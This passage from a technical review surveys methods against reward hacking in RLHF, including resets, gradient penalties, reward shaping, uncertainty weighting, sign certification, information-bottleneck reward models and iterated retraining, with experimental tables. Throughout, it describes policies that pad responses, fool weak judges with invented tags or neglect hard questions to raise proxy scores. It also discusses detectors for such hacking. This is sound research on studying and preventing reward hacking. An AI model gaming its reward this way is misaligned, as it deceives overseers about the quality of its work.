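The last step has a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most a, and that a share p of the pairs sampled from the policy are similar but differ by more than b in proxy reward, where b is larger than a. Then

reward model's loss − lowest possible loss ≥ 2 · [σ(b) − σ(a)]² · p

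The loss is the usual one for human comparisons. With a = 0.1 and b = 2, the bracketed term is 0.36, so if a tenth of the pairs are like this, the loss is at least 0.025 above its minimum.

By this bound, many sharp differences prove that the reward model is wrong, but a reward model without them can still be wrong. For example, one that adds a little reward for every extra sentence has no sharp differences, yet it still rewards padding.

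The proof also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a normal distribution around a mean. Text is discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between two texts is hard to define. Distance in meaning would be a natural measure, but changing one digit in a correct mathematical answer can make it wrong. The argument is therefore a reason to run experiments on language models, but it doesn't guarantee that the result holds for them.

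Gradient descent drifts towards flat optima even without a gradient penalty, mostly late in training after the reward has levelled off. Resetting the reference model lets training go through this late phase several times, each time starting from a policy on which the reward model is more accurate. Resetting as soon as the reward stalls, as ProRL does, would cut these phases short.

Ackermann and colleagues checked this with a 1-billion-parameter model, measuring the sharpness of the optimum as the largest drop in reward across 32 random changes to the weights. At the start of each round, the gradient grew suddenly and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the size of the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses all fell together. This pattern fits the argument, but the three quantities might also fall together because the policy is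 converging.

### Resets on summaries with a gold reward

The main test was on summarising Reddit posts. Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy, and to compare the finished policies' summaries with reference summaries. Their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation and made one update per batch. They tuned the KL coefficient for the runs with and without resets.

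| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the four models but none for Qwen2.5 1.5B, where ordinary GRPO already did very well. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained without them. Resets hardly changed DPO's results, unlike in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

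Exact resets are equivalent to a smaller β, so one could object that the penalty in the ordinary runs was too strong. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in three ways with the smaller Pythia model.

They first varied β without resets and plotted the gold score against the divergence from the initial model. No value of β matched the runs with resets.

They then compared a run at β = 0.06 without resets to one at β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps. The two should have similar targets by step 1,200, according to the identity. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Better optimisation of the proxy can't explain this difference, so Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't account for it.

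Finally, Ackermann and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference but lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same target as resets would. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They argue that a reset keeps the policy near the region of accurate rewards that the previous round found, while a falling β only lets it move further from the initial model.

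These tests show that the path of training matters as well as its target. They support the flatness argument less directly, because another effect of the path could also raise the gold reward. Longer rounds gave better results, as both explanations predict, but rounds of 400 steps take too much compute to use routinely.

### Adding the gradient to the objective

Resets need many steps and keep the gradient small only indirectly. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also penalise the gradient itself. The policy maximises

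J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no KL penalty and no reference model.

Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. The program instead estimates it by computing an ordinary gradient twice.

1. It samples responses, scores them and computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, which is −J.
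2. It moves the weights a small distance h along g₁, in the direction that makes the loss worse.
3. It computes a second gradient, g₂, at the shifted weights, using the same responses.
4. It restores the original weights and updates them with g₁ + (γ/h) · (g₂ − g₁).

The difference between g₂ and g₁ measures how quickly the gradient changes, and adding it steers the weights towards places where the gradient is smaller. In the mathematics experiments, γ and h were both 0.001, so g₁ cancelled and the program used only g₂. This is nearly the same as sharpness-aware minimisation, an established technique for finding flat optima in supervised learning.

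The extra gradient raised the time for one policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds on a mathematics task. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer. Strictly speaking, the shifted policy should generate its own responses for the second gradient, but Ackermann and colleagues found that this nearly doubled the running time and usually gave worse results, probably because fresh samples add noise.

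### The gradient penalty with learned reward models

For a more general test, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and later judged the trained policies. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
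| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty scored highest at every model size, beating the KL penalty by 6.4 points for the largest model and by less than 2 points for the other two. The researchers tried at least as many KL coefficients as values of γ, so this lead didn't come from more tuning. But they stopped each run early according to its win rate during training, so the scores don't show whether the policy would have started hacking the reward later.

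Resetting the reference model performed worse than an ordinary KL penalty with the two larger models. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the initial fine-tuning and training the reward model. The middle column below shows the run from the previous table.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% in 30 minutes | 27.6% in 41 minutes | 38.5% in 20 minutes |
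| Resets | 22.3% in 33 minutes | 27.1% in 35 minutes | 42.4% in 15 minutes |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% in 22 minutes | 29.2% in 9 minutes | 40.2% in 17 minutes |

The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all three runs and took less time. Resets won only in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. This fits poorly with the claim that resets protect against reward errors, because if they did, they should help most when the reward model is weak. Three runs are too few to be conclusive. On this task, resets and the KL penalty averaged almost the same, at 30.6% and 30.4%.

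The gradient penalty did less well on the summaries with a gold reward. Its best score was 58.4%, in single runs with Pythia 1B that compared ways of implementing it. If this is the same win rate as in the main summary table, the penalty did worse than both the KL penalty (62.2%) and resets (78.1%). These runs weren't meant to compare methods and may have had a different length, but they suggest that the gradient penalty's advantage doesn't hold on every task.

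The gradient penalty kept the reward model accurate. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a strong gradient penalty, the reward model's loss on the Qwen model's responses fell below its level at the start of training. They didn't see this with resets or a KL penalty.

### Judges and checked answers

The largest effects came from school-level mathematics with a weak language model (1.5 billion parameters) as judge. The judge received the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. For comparison, Ackermann and colleagues also trained with a program that checked the answers. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

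| Method | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, checked | 1.5B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to fool the judge and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, while the smaller one filled its answers with extra brackets and invented tags. Both penalties prevented the worst of these failures, but policies trained with the gradient penalty were 12 to 17 points more accurate than those trained with the KL penalty. The researchers reused penalty strengths from earlier experiments without tuning them here, so a better KL coefficient might narrow the gap.

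A gradient penalty can also reduce the need for a better judge. Training with the penalty and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes and gave about the same accuracy as 88 minutes of training with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty.

The gradient penalty also helped when a program checked the answers, so not all of its benefit comes from preventing the policy from exploiting a judge's errors. It may have helped there partly because correct formatting earned up to 3 points and a correct answer only up to 2, and the policy without a penalty concentrated on formatting.

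On a harder set of mathematics problems, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps and fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest questions stayed near its peak. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call the unpenalised model's focus on easy questions a form of reward hacking. It also resembles coverage collapse, since the average reward can rise while correct answers to hard questions become rarer. If it is coverage collapse, the penalty may be improving optimisation as well as limiting reward hacking, but no experiment separates the two effects.

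### Gradient size as a warning sign

When the smaller policy trained against the judge without a penalty, its gradient began to grow as its true accuracy started to fall. Gradient size could therefore help detect reward hacking with little extra computation, because training already computes the gradient and measuring its size requires no gold model or human rater.

The toy example shows why the alarm can work and when it would fail. The table lists the exact solutions for a policy with one adjustable weight per response as β decreases.

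| β | Share of padded responses | Average true reward | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 1% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 54% | −0.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.33 | 91% | −0.82 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | More than 99% | −1.00 | 0.005 |

The gradient doubles while the policy is shifting to padded responses, because it then produces both padded and ordinary responses and their scores differ widely. Once the policy almost always pads, there are few ordinary responses left for comparison and the gradient nearly vanishes. A large gradient is therefore a warning sign only during the change to hacking. A developer who looked only at the final policy would see a small gradient and a high proxy reward.

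A growing gradient doesn't always mean reward hacking. Noisy advantages and oversized updates also make it rise sharply, even when every reward is correct. A small gradient can mean training is stuck, as in coverage collapse or when a reward model gives all likely responses similar scores.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy reward may have optima that are flat but wrong. A gradient penalty could then lead the policy into reward hacking, and the small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments. The toy policy that always pads is an optimum of this kind, because small changes to its weights barely alter its responses.

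## Correcting the reward signal inside the policy update

A developer can correct the reward model's scores, or the advantages computed from them, just before they are used to update the policy. Resets and gradient penalties leave the scores unchanged. In principle, correcting them helps with both reward hacking and unstable training, since a badly overrated response teaches the policy the wrong behaviour and also adds noise to the update. Three such corrections have reduced reward hacking in experiments. Only one, bounded reward shaping, also has direct evidence of steadier training, and most of that evidence concerns PPO's value model.

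### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace each score with the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the response to one from the initial model:

shaped reward = average of σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref))

The average runs over one or more reference responses y_ref, which the initial model generates for the same prompt. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The function σ is steepest at zero, where most responses start, and flattens as scores rise above the reference score.

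| Response | Original score | Shaped reward, many references |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.41 |
| Good | 1 | 0.63 |
| Padded | 3 | 0.92 |

Shaping reduces the padded response's lead over the good one from 2 times to 1.2 times the good one's lead over the plain one. Even a score of 300 would give a shaped reward of 0.995, so a rare response with a huge score can't dominate the average. With the best KL coefficient for each reward, the exact solution's true reward is 0.56 with shaping and 0.48 without it. But shaping doesn't change the order of the responses, so a weak enough KL penalty still leads to padding.

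Flattening the top of the scale makes sense if high scores are the least reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference matched a language-model judge's win rates up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference, but matched them less closely above that.

Shaping should also make PPO's value model easier to train. The value model learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow, so a few extreme rewards can dominate its updates. Its errors then pass directly into the advantages. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999 this limit is a million, which is far too loose to support the argument. A better reason is that a reward that always lies between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above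 0.25, although the KL penalty adds some variance.

### Shaping helps most when there is a value model

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared several ways of transforming the reward. They tested every method after one pass through the data, without picking the best checkpoint. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates against the initial model.

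| Reward | AlpacaEval | Response length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised with a running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

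Clipping probably failed because its upper limit follows the running mean, so the limit rises as the policy learns to get higher scores. In a separate test, fixed upper limits did reduce hacking.

The rescaled reward did almost as well as PAR, although it doesn't level off at high scores. This suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from making rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so PAR shrinks every difference between scores at least fourfold, while the KL coefficient stayed at 0.005. Fu and colleagues also found that raising this coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any shaping. The comparison therefore needs a PPO run with a well-tuned KL penalty. During a second pass through the data, however, PAR's win rate stayed high while that of the rescaled reward fell.

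In a second set of experiments, which used four models and several algorithms, reward hacking and unstable optimisation appeared as separate events. With the unchanged reward, the win rate first fell while the proxy reward rose, and in some runs the proxy reward later collapsed too. Advantage actor–critic (A2C) trains a value model, as PPO does, but doesn't use clipping.

| Algorithm | Model | Unchanged reward | PAR |
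|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse to a 0% win rate | Stable |
| PPO | Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Win rate above 60% |
| A2C | Gemma2-2B | Hacking, then collapse to 40% | About 74% |
| A2C | Llama3.1-8B | Stable | Stable |
| GRPO | Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, from 68% down to 52% | Milder hacking, about 62% |
| GRPO | Qwen3-4B | Stable, about 84% | Stable, about 81% |

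GRPO has no value model, so these runs work as a rough ablation. The collapses occurred only with algorithms that train a value model, and PAR made less difference under GRPO. The value model's training loss was also steadier with PAR. These results are good evidence that shaping stabilises value learning. The remaining effect under GRPO suggests that shaping also reduces hacking a little, though GRPO's standardisation undoes some of the change. In the toy group of four responses (two plain, one good and one padded), shaping only lowers the padded response's advantage from 1.63 to 1.55 and raises the good one's from 0 to 0.21.

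PAR hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training. DPO often did as well as PAR or better on these conversation datasets, reaching about 74% on Llama3.1-8B.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

PAR treats all high scores alike. Pan and colleagues propose uncertainty-aware reward modelling (UARM), which is designed to reduce the influence of only those scores that are likely to be wrong. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons and predicts a range of scores for each response.

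1. The reward model outputs a series of quantiles. With eleven of them, they divide the possible ratings into ten bins, each with about a 10% chance of containing the real rating. The median serves as the score.
2. The program tests these bins on ratings that it kept out of training. For each response, it counts how many neighbouring bins it needs to cover the real rating, always taking the narrowest block of a given number of bins.
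3. It finds the number of bins that covers 90% of these ratings. If that number is eight, the range for any new response is its narrowest block of eight bins.

Step 3 is a form of conformal prediction, which calibrates ranges without assuming a particular distribution. It guarantees that a range contains the real rating at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new responses resemble the calibration data. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition as the policy changes. The guarantee is weakest on the responses most likely to exploit the reward model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if responses shift far from the calibration data.

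A wide range lowers the response's influence on the update. For response i, UARM computes

nᵢ = width of the range / 1.645

s² = variance of the group's scores − average of nᵢ²

Aᵢ = [s² / (s² + nᵢ²)] · (rᵢ − group mean) / s

Here nᵢ estimates the noise in the score, and s² is the variance left after the noise is removed. The program keeps s² just above zero. For normally distributed errors, the full width of a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations, so dividing that width by 1.645 doubles the noise estimate and makes the method more cautious than its derivation implies.

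If every score in a group is equally noisy, UARM multiplies GRPO's advantages by s, the standard deviation the scores would have without noise, divided by their actual standard deviation. When noise makes up 96% of the variance, all the advantages shrink to a fifth of their usual size. This counteracts GRPO's tendency to magnify meaningless differences between nearly identical scores, so UARM could improve stability as well as reduce hacking.

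It works less well when one score is far too high. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a brief tip loses to a long answer full of buzzwords. Suppose the noise is 12 for the long answer and 1 for each of the other three.

| Response | Score | GRPO advantage | UARM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, brief tip | 8 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Long answer | 20 | 1.66 | 0.19 |

UARM nearly removes the reward for the overrated long answer, but it penalises the good tip more than twice as much as GRPO does. The long answer still counts fully towards the group mean of 9, which leaves the tip below average, and UARM then divides by a smaller number. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean as well would address this.

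Pan and colleagues tested only the reward model. They kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in real ratings the model's scores explained (R²).

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
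| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM was slightly better at identifying reliable scores than the best of about a dozen other methods. The experiments don't train a policy, so they don't measure reward hacking or stability, although the abstract claims that UARM reduces hacking. The experiments also don't test the ranges and the reweighting separately.

### Would a small change to the reward model reverse the update?

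UARM's weights are always positive, so it can shrink an advantage but never change its sign, which determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign.

A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers h, its features, and computes the score as w·h + b, where w is a list of weights. The advantage is the score minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If h̄ is the group's average feature list, changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h − h̄). The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has size

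Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance between the two feature lists. This is the sign-preservation radius. It is small when a response scores close to the group mean or has unusual features.

The method, sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), replaces each advantage with the least favourable value that a weight change of size ε could produce:

corrected advantage = A · (1 − ε/Δ)

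Suppose the toy reward model has two features, completeness and length, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The good response has features (1, 0), the padded one (0, 6) and the plain one (0, 0), so their scores are the usual 1, 3 and 0. The table shows a group of one plain, two good and one padded response, with ε = 0.5.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius Δ | Corrected advantage |
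|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1.25 | 1.58 | 0.79 | −0.46 |
| Good (each) | −0.25 | 1.58 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Padded | 1.75 | 4.53 | 0.39 | −0.51 |

The correction reverses two wrong signs, so the padded response is now penalised because its high score depends on its unusual length, and the good responses gain probability. Ono and colleagues set ε for each batch so that a chosen share of responses have a radius below it. Training then pushes those responses in the opposite direction.

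Reversing signs also creates a new source of instability, because a tiny change in one score can switch the update from strongly reinforcing the good responses to strongly discouraging them. If the padded response scored 2.1, the good responses would be just below the group mean, and their corrected advantage would be +0.77. If it scored 1.9, they would be just above the mean, and their corrected advantage would be −0.77. Setting negative weights to zero would prevent this jump, but it would also remove the useful reversals in the table.

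### Large gains at the end of training, smaller ones at the peak

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with the same version of GRPO without the correction, an ensemble, and two other remedies for reward hacking. They tuned each method's settings using the gold model, which was either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The table gives each method's win rate against reference responses at the end of training.

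| Task and model | Initial model | GRPO | Best other remedy | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

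SignCert-PO helped most where plain GRPO hacked the reward badly. With Pythia 1B, GRPO peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Good early stopping would have closed most of the 39-point gap in final scores, since the two methods' peaks were only about 6 points apart.

In an ablation of the radius, Ono and colleagues ignored the features and weighted responses only by the size of their advantage. The win rate was 54.3%, so about 33 of the 39 points came from distrusting scores near the group mean. Including the features added another 6, although unusual features were supposed to expose hacked responses.

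The correction also has to be the right strength. For Pythia 1B, reversing 10% of the updates gave 20.3%, no better than GRPO, while reversing 40% gave the best result. When the reward model was trained on twenty times as many comparisons and had begun to overfit, GRPO scored 64.1% and SignCert-PO did worse at every strength. A developer without a gold model would find it hard to choose the right strength. SignCert-PO also still needs the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed with or without the correction when the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001.

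Ono and colleagues measured hacking well but gave less attention to stability. During training, the signs of the proxy and gold models' advantages differed less often, and the proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed near 60% instead of falling towards chance. The final win rate also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 5.4, but this could be due to less hacking. They didn't report gradient noise or the distance between successive policies, which would show whether the jumps in sign matter in practice.

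SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time, because the reward model has already calculated the features. But it can only detect errors that a small change in the weights would reverse. If a padded response scores far above the group mean and has ordinary features, its radius is large and the correction barely changes it.

### Filtering features and penalising outliers

SignCert-PO uses whatever features the reward model has learned. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to make the reward model learn better features, then use those features to detect and penalise unusual responses.

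Their reward model, InfoRM, contains an information bottleneck. It first compresses each response into a short list of numbers with some random noise added, then computes the score from this list. Training maximises

E[log σ(r_w − r_l) − λ · (K_w + K_l)]

The first term is the usual one for predicting which response people preferred. K_w and K_l are the KL divergences of the preferred and rejected responses' compressed lists from a fixed normal distribution, and λ sets their weight. A list that carried no information about the response would match the fixed distribution and add no penalty. The reward model therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

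InfoRM's bottleneck removes features that don't help predict people's choices, but features that cause hacking can also help predict those choices. Response length often does, so the bottleneck may keep it. Even so, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. InfoRM was also 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and about equally accurate on data like its training set.

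Miao and colleagues then noticed that hacked responses lie far from the initial model's responses in the compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference as larger when the initial model's responses vary little in that direction:

D = √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)]

Here s is a response's compressed list, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the initial model's lists. The IBL penalty replaces the KL penalty and subtracts γ · D from each score. If D were 5 for the padded response and 1 for the others, then with γ = 0.75 the toy scores would change from 0, 1 and 3 to −0.75, 0.25 and −0.75.

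IBL and the KL penalty restrict different things. A policy that always gives the good response has a KL divergence of 0.94 because its responses vary less, but the IBL penalty on each good response stays the same. A policy that rarely hacks can have a tiny KL divergence, but IBL still applies the full penalty to every outlier. IBL therefore allows the policy to change more freely among familiar kinds of response. But it doesn't preserve variety or limit the size of an update, and it penalises excellent responses of a kind the initial model never gave.

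The same distance can be used to detect reward hacking. If the compressed lists are roughly normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, so a program can flag responses whose D² would be that large less than 1% of the time under the initial model. In training with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early on and rose sharply later. The detector needs no human ratings during training, but it works only with InfoRM's features, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's feature space were often harmless.

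### The best penalty depends on the prompts

Miao and colleagues used PPO to train four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of prompts that called for helpful or harmless replies. All the results in the table use InfoRM as the reward model, to isolate the effect of the penalty. The figures are win rates for IBL against no penalty and against a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4, with ties counted as half a win.

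| Model | Helpful, against no penalty | Helpful, against KL | Harmless, against no penalty | Harmless, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.0% | 72.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 52.5% | 72.8% | 62.9% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 67.1% | 57.6% | 52.1% |

On helpful prompts, InfoRM showed little sign of hacking, so IBL added little and the KL penalty limited the policy's improvement. On harmless prompts, where InfoRM's win rate still declined late in training, both penalties helped by similar amounts. IBL's advantage is that one setting worked for both kinds of prompt. A weaker KL penalty might narrow the gap on helpful prompts but would give less protection on harmless ones.

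InfoRM's bottleneck alone did not always beat an ordinary reward model combined with a KL penalty. On harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B trained with InfoRM and no penalty won 29.7% of comparisons against the same model trained with that combination, and lost 37.8%.

The evidence on hacking comes from win rates during training, the outlier detector, and GPT-4, which labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-topic or repetitive. The three agree, but the detector can't test IBL independently because IBL directly penalises the distance the detector measures. GPT-4's labels would also miss responses that were well written but wrong.

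The paper's evidence of stability is that win rates don't fall late in training. Reward hacking or failed optimisation could cause such a fall, and Miao and colleagues attribute it to hacking. The paper doesn't measure the updates themselves, so its experiments can't show whether IBL makes optimisation more stable when the reward is correct.

### Solving several reward problems is a different goal

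InfoRM and IBL both address the same problem. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) aims to design RLHF and DPO algorithms, with theoretical guarantees, that handle three problems at once: unreliable labels in the comparison data, reward hacking and needlessly long responses.

All three remedies concern what the policy learns to prefer. The method is therefore joint in that it combines reward-side remedies, but it doesn't target unstable optimisation.

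## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

The corrections in the previous section apply to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model in rounds. People compare responses from the latest policy, the reward model learns from their choices, and the policy then trains against the new scores. Retraining reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. It also creates a feedback loop, because each model trains on what the other produces. Several methods for managing this loop have improved results in small experiments, but much of the gain often comes from simpler changes, such as resetting the reference model or providing direct access to the right answers.

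### Why new comparisons help

A comparison can correct the reward model's error on padding only if exactly one of the two responses is padded. In the toy example, about 2% of pairs sampled from the initial model meet this condition. The share rises to half when the policy pads 54% of its responses, but falls back to 2% when it pads 99%, because nearly every pair then contains two padded responses.

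Wolf and colleagues studied this process over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains became small after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance.

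The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the initial model each round. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimised twice did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Reward hacking had lowered the policy's entropy, leaving too little variety in its outputs for the optimiser to improve it in later rounds.

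### How the loop can feed on itself

Suppose a reward model can only reward or penalise length, and the policy can give a plain response of one sentence, a good response of two or a padded response of six. While the policy mostly gives plain and good responses, people prefer the longer one, so the reward model rewards length and the policy starts to pad. People then prefer the shorter responses, so the retrained reward model penalises length and the policy moves to plain responses. People then prefer longer responses again, so the policy keeps alternating between padded and plain responses even though every label is correct.

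Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a game between a leader and a follower. The policy leads by choosing its weights θ. The reward model follows by choosing the weights φ*(θ) that best fit people's judgements of that policy's responses. If J is the usual RLHF objective, a policy that anticipated the retraining would maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)). The chain rule splits the gradient of this into two terms:

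full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Standard iterated RLHF omits the other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. This term measures how a change in the policy would change the next reward model and, through it, the policy's future score.

In one special case, people give numerical ratings, and the reward model minimises squared error and can freely adjust a constant in its score. Its average error on the responses it trains on is then zero, so after retraining, the policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, however crude the reward model is. A policy that fully anticipated retraining would therefore be maximising the true reward. Without the steering term, the policy moves towards whatever the current reward model overrates, and retraining corrects that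 error only after the policy has moved.

Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse and argue that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. But if the responses that exploit these errors are labelled correctly, retraining should lower their scores. The problem persists only if correcting one error creates or revives another, as it does for the length-only reward model. This happens when the reward model is too simple or forgets earlier comparisons.

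### What the derivation assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. The reward model then has exactly one best fit, which shifts smoothly as the policy changes. The loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex. In a toy experiment with a small neural reward model, Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature at 81 points during training and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

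The derivation also assumes that the reward model reaches its best fit before each policy update, but in practice retraining usually stops before that point. The labels must be accurate too, because the steering term favours any response that will raise the policy's scores after retraining. If labellers preferred padded responses, the term would encourage padding.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

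The remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing term to each response's score:

effective reward = r(x,y) + γ · ḡ · I(x,y)

The response's influence, I(x,y), is how the reward model's weights would shift if this response counted slightly more in retraining. ḡ is the direction of weight change that would raise the policy's average score fastest, and γ sets the strength of the correction. At γ = 1, the corrected reward is the one used in the full gradient.

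Computing the influence exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the reward model. A first-order approximation drops this matrix and considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. With squared error, the correction becomes

−γ · (r(x,y) − true reward) · ‖∇r‖²

Here ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights, whereas the gradient penalty discussed earlier concerns the policy's weights. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. If each toy response had its own adjustable score, ‖∇r‖² would be 1, and the padded response's score would fall from 3 to 1 at γ = 0.5, or to its true reward of −1 at γ = 1.

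This version requires the true reward, which RLHF lacks. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just cut the padded response's score from 3 to 2.5, lookahead treats the response as still overrated and subtracts a further 0.5γ. In effect, it assumes that scores will keep moving in the same direction.

### Results in the toy setting and on Llama

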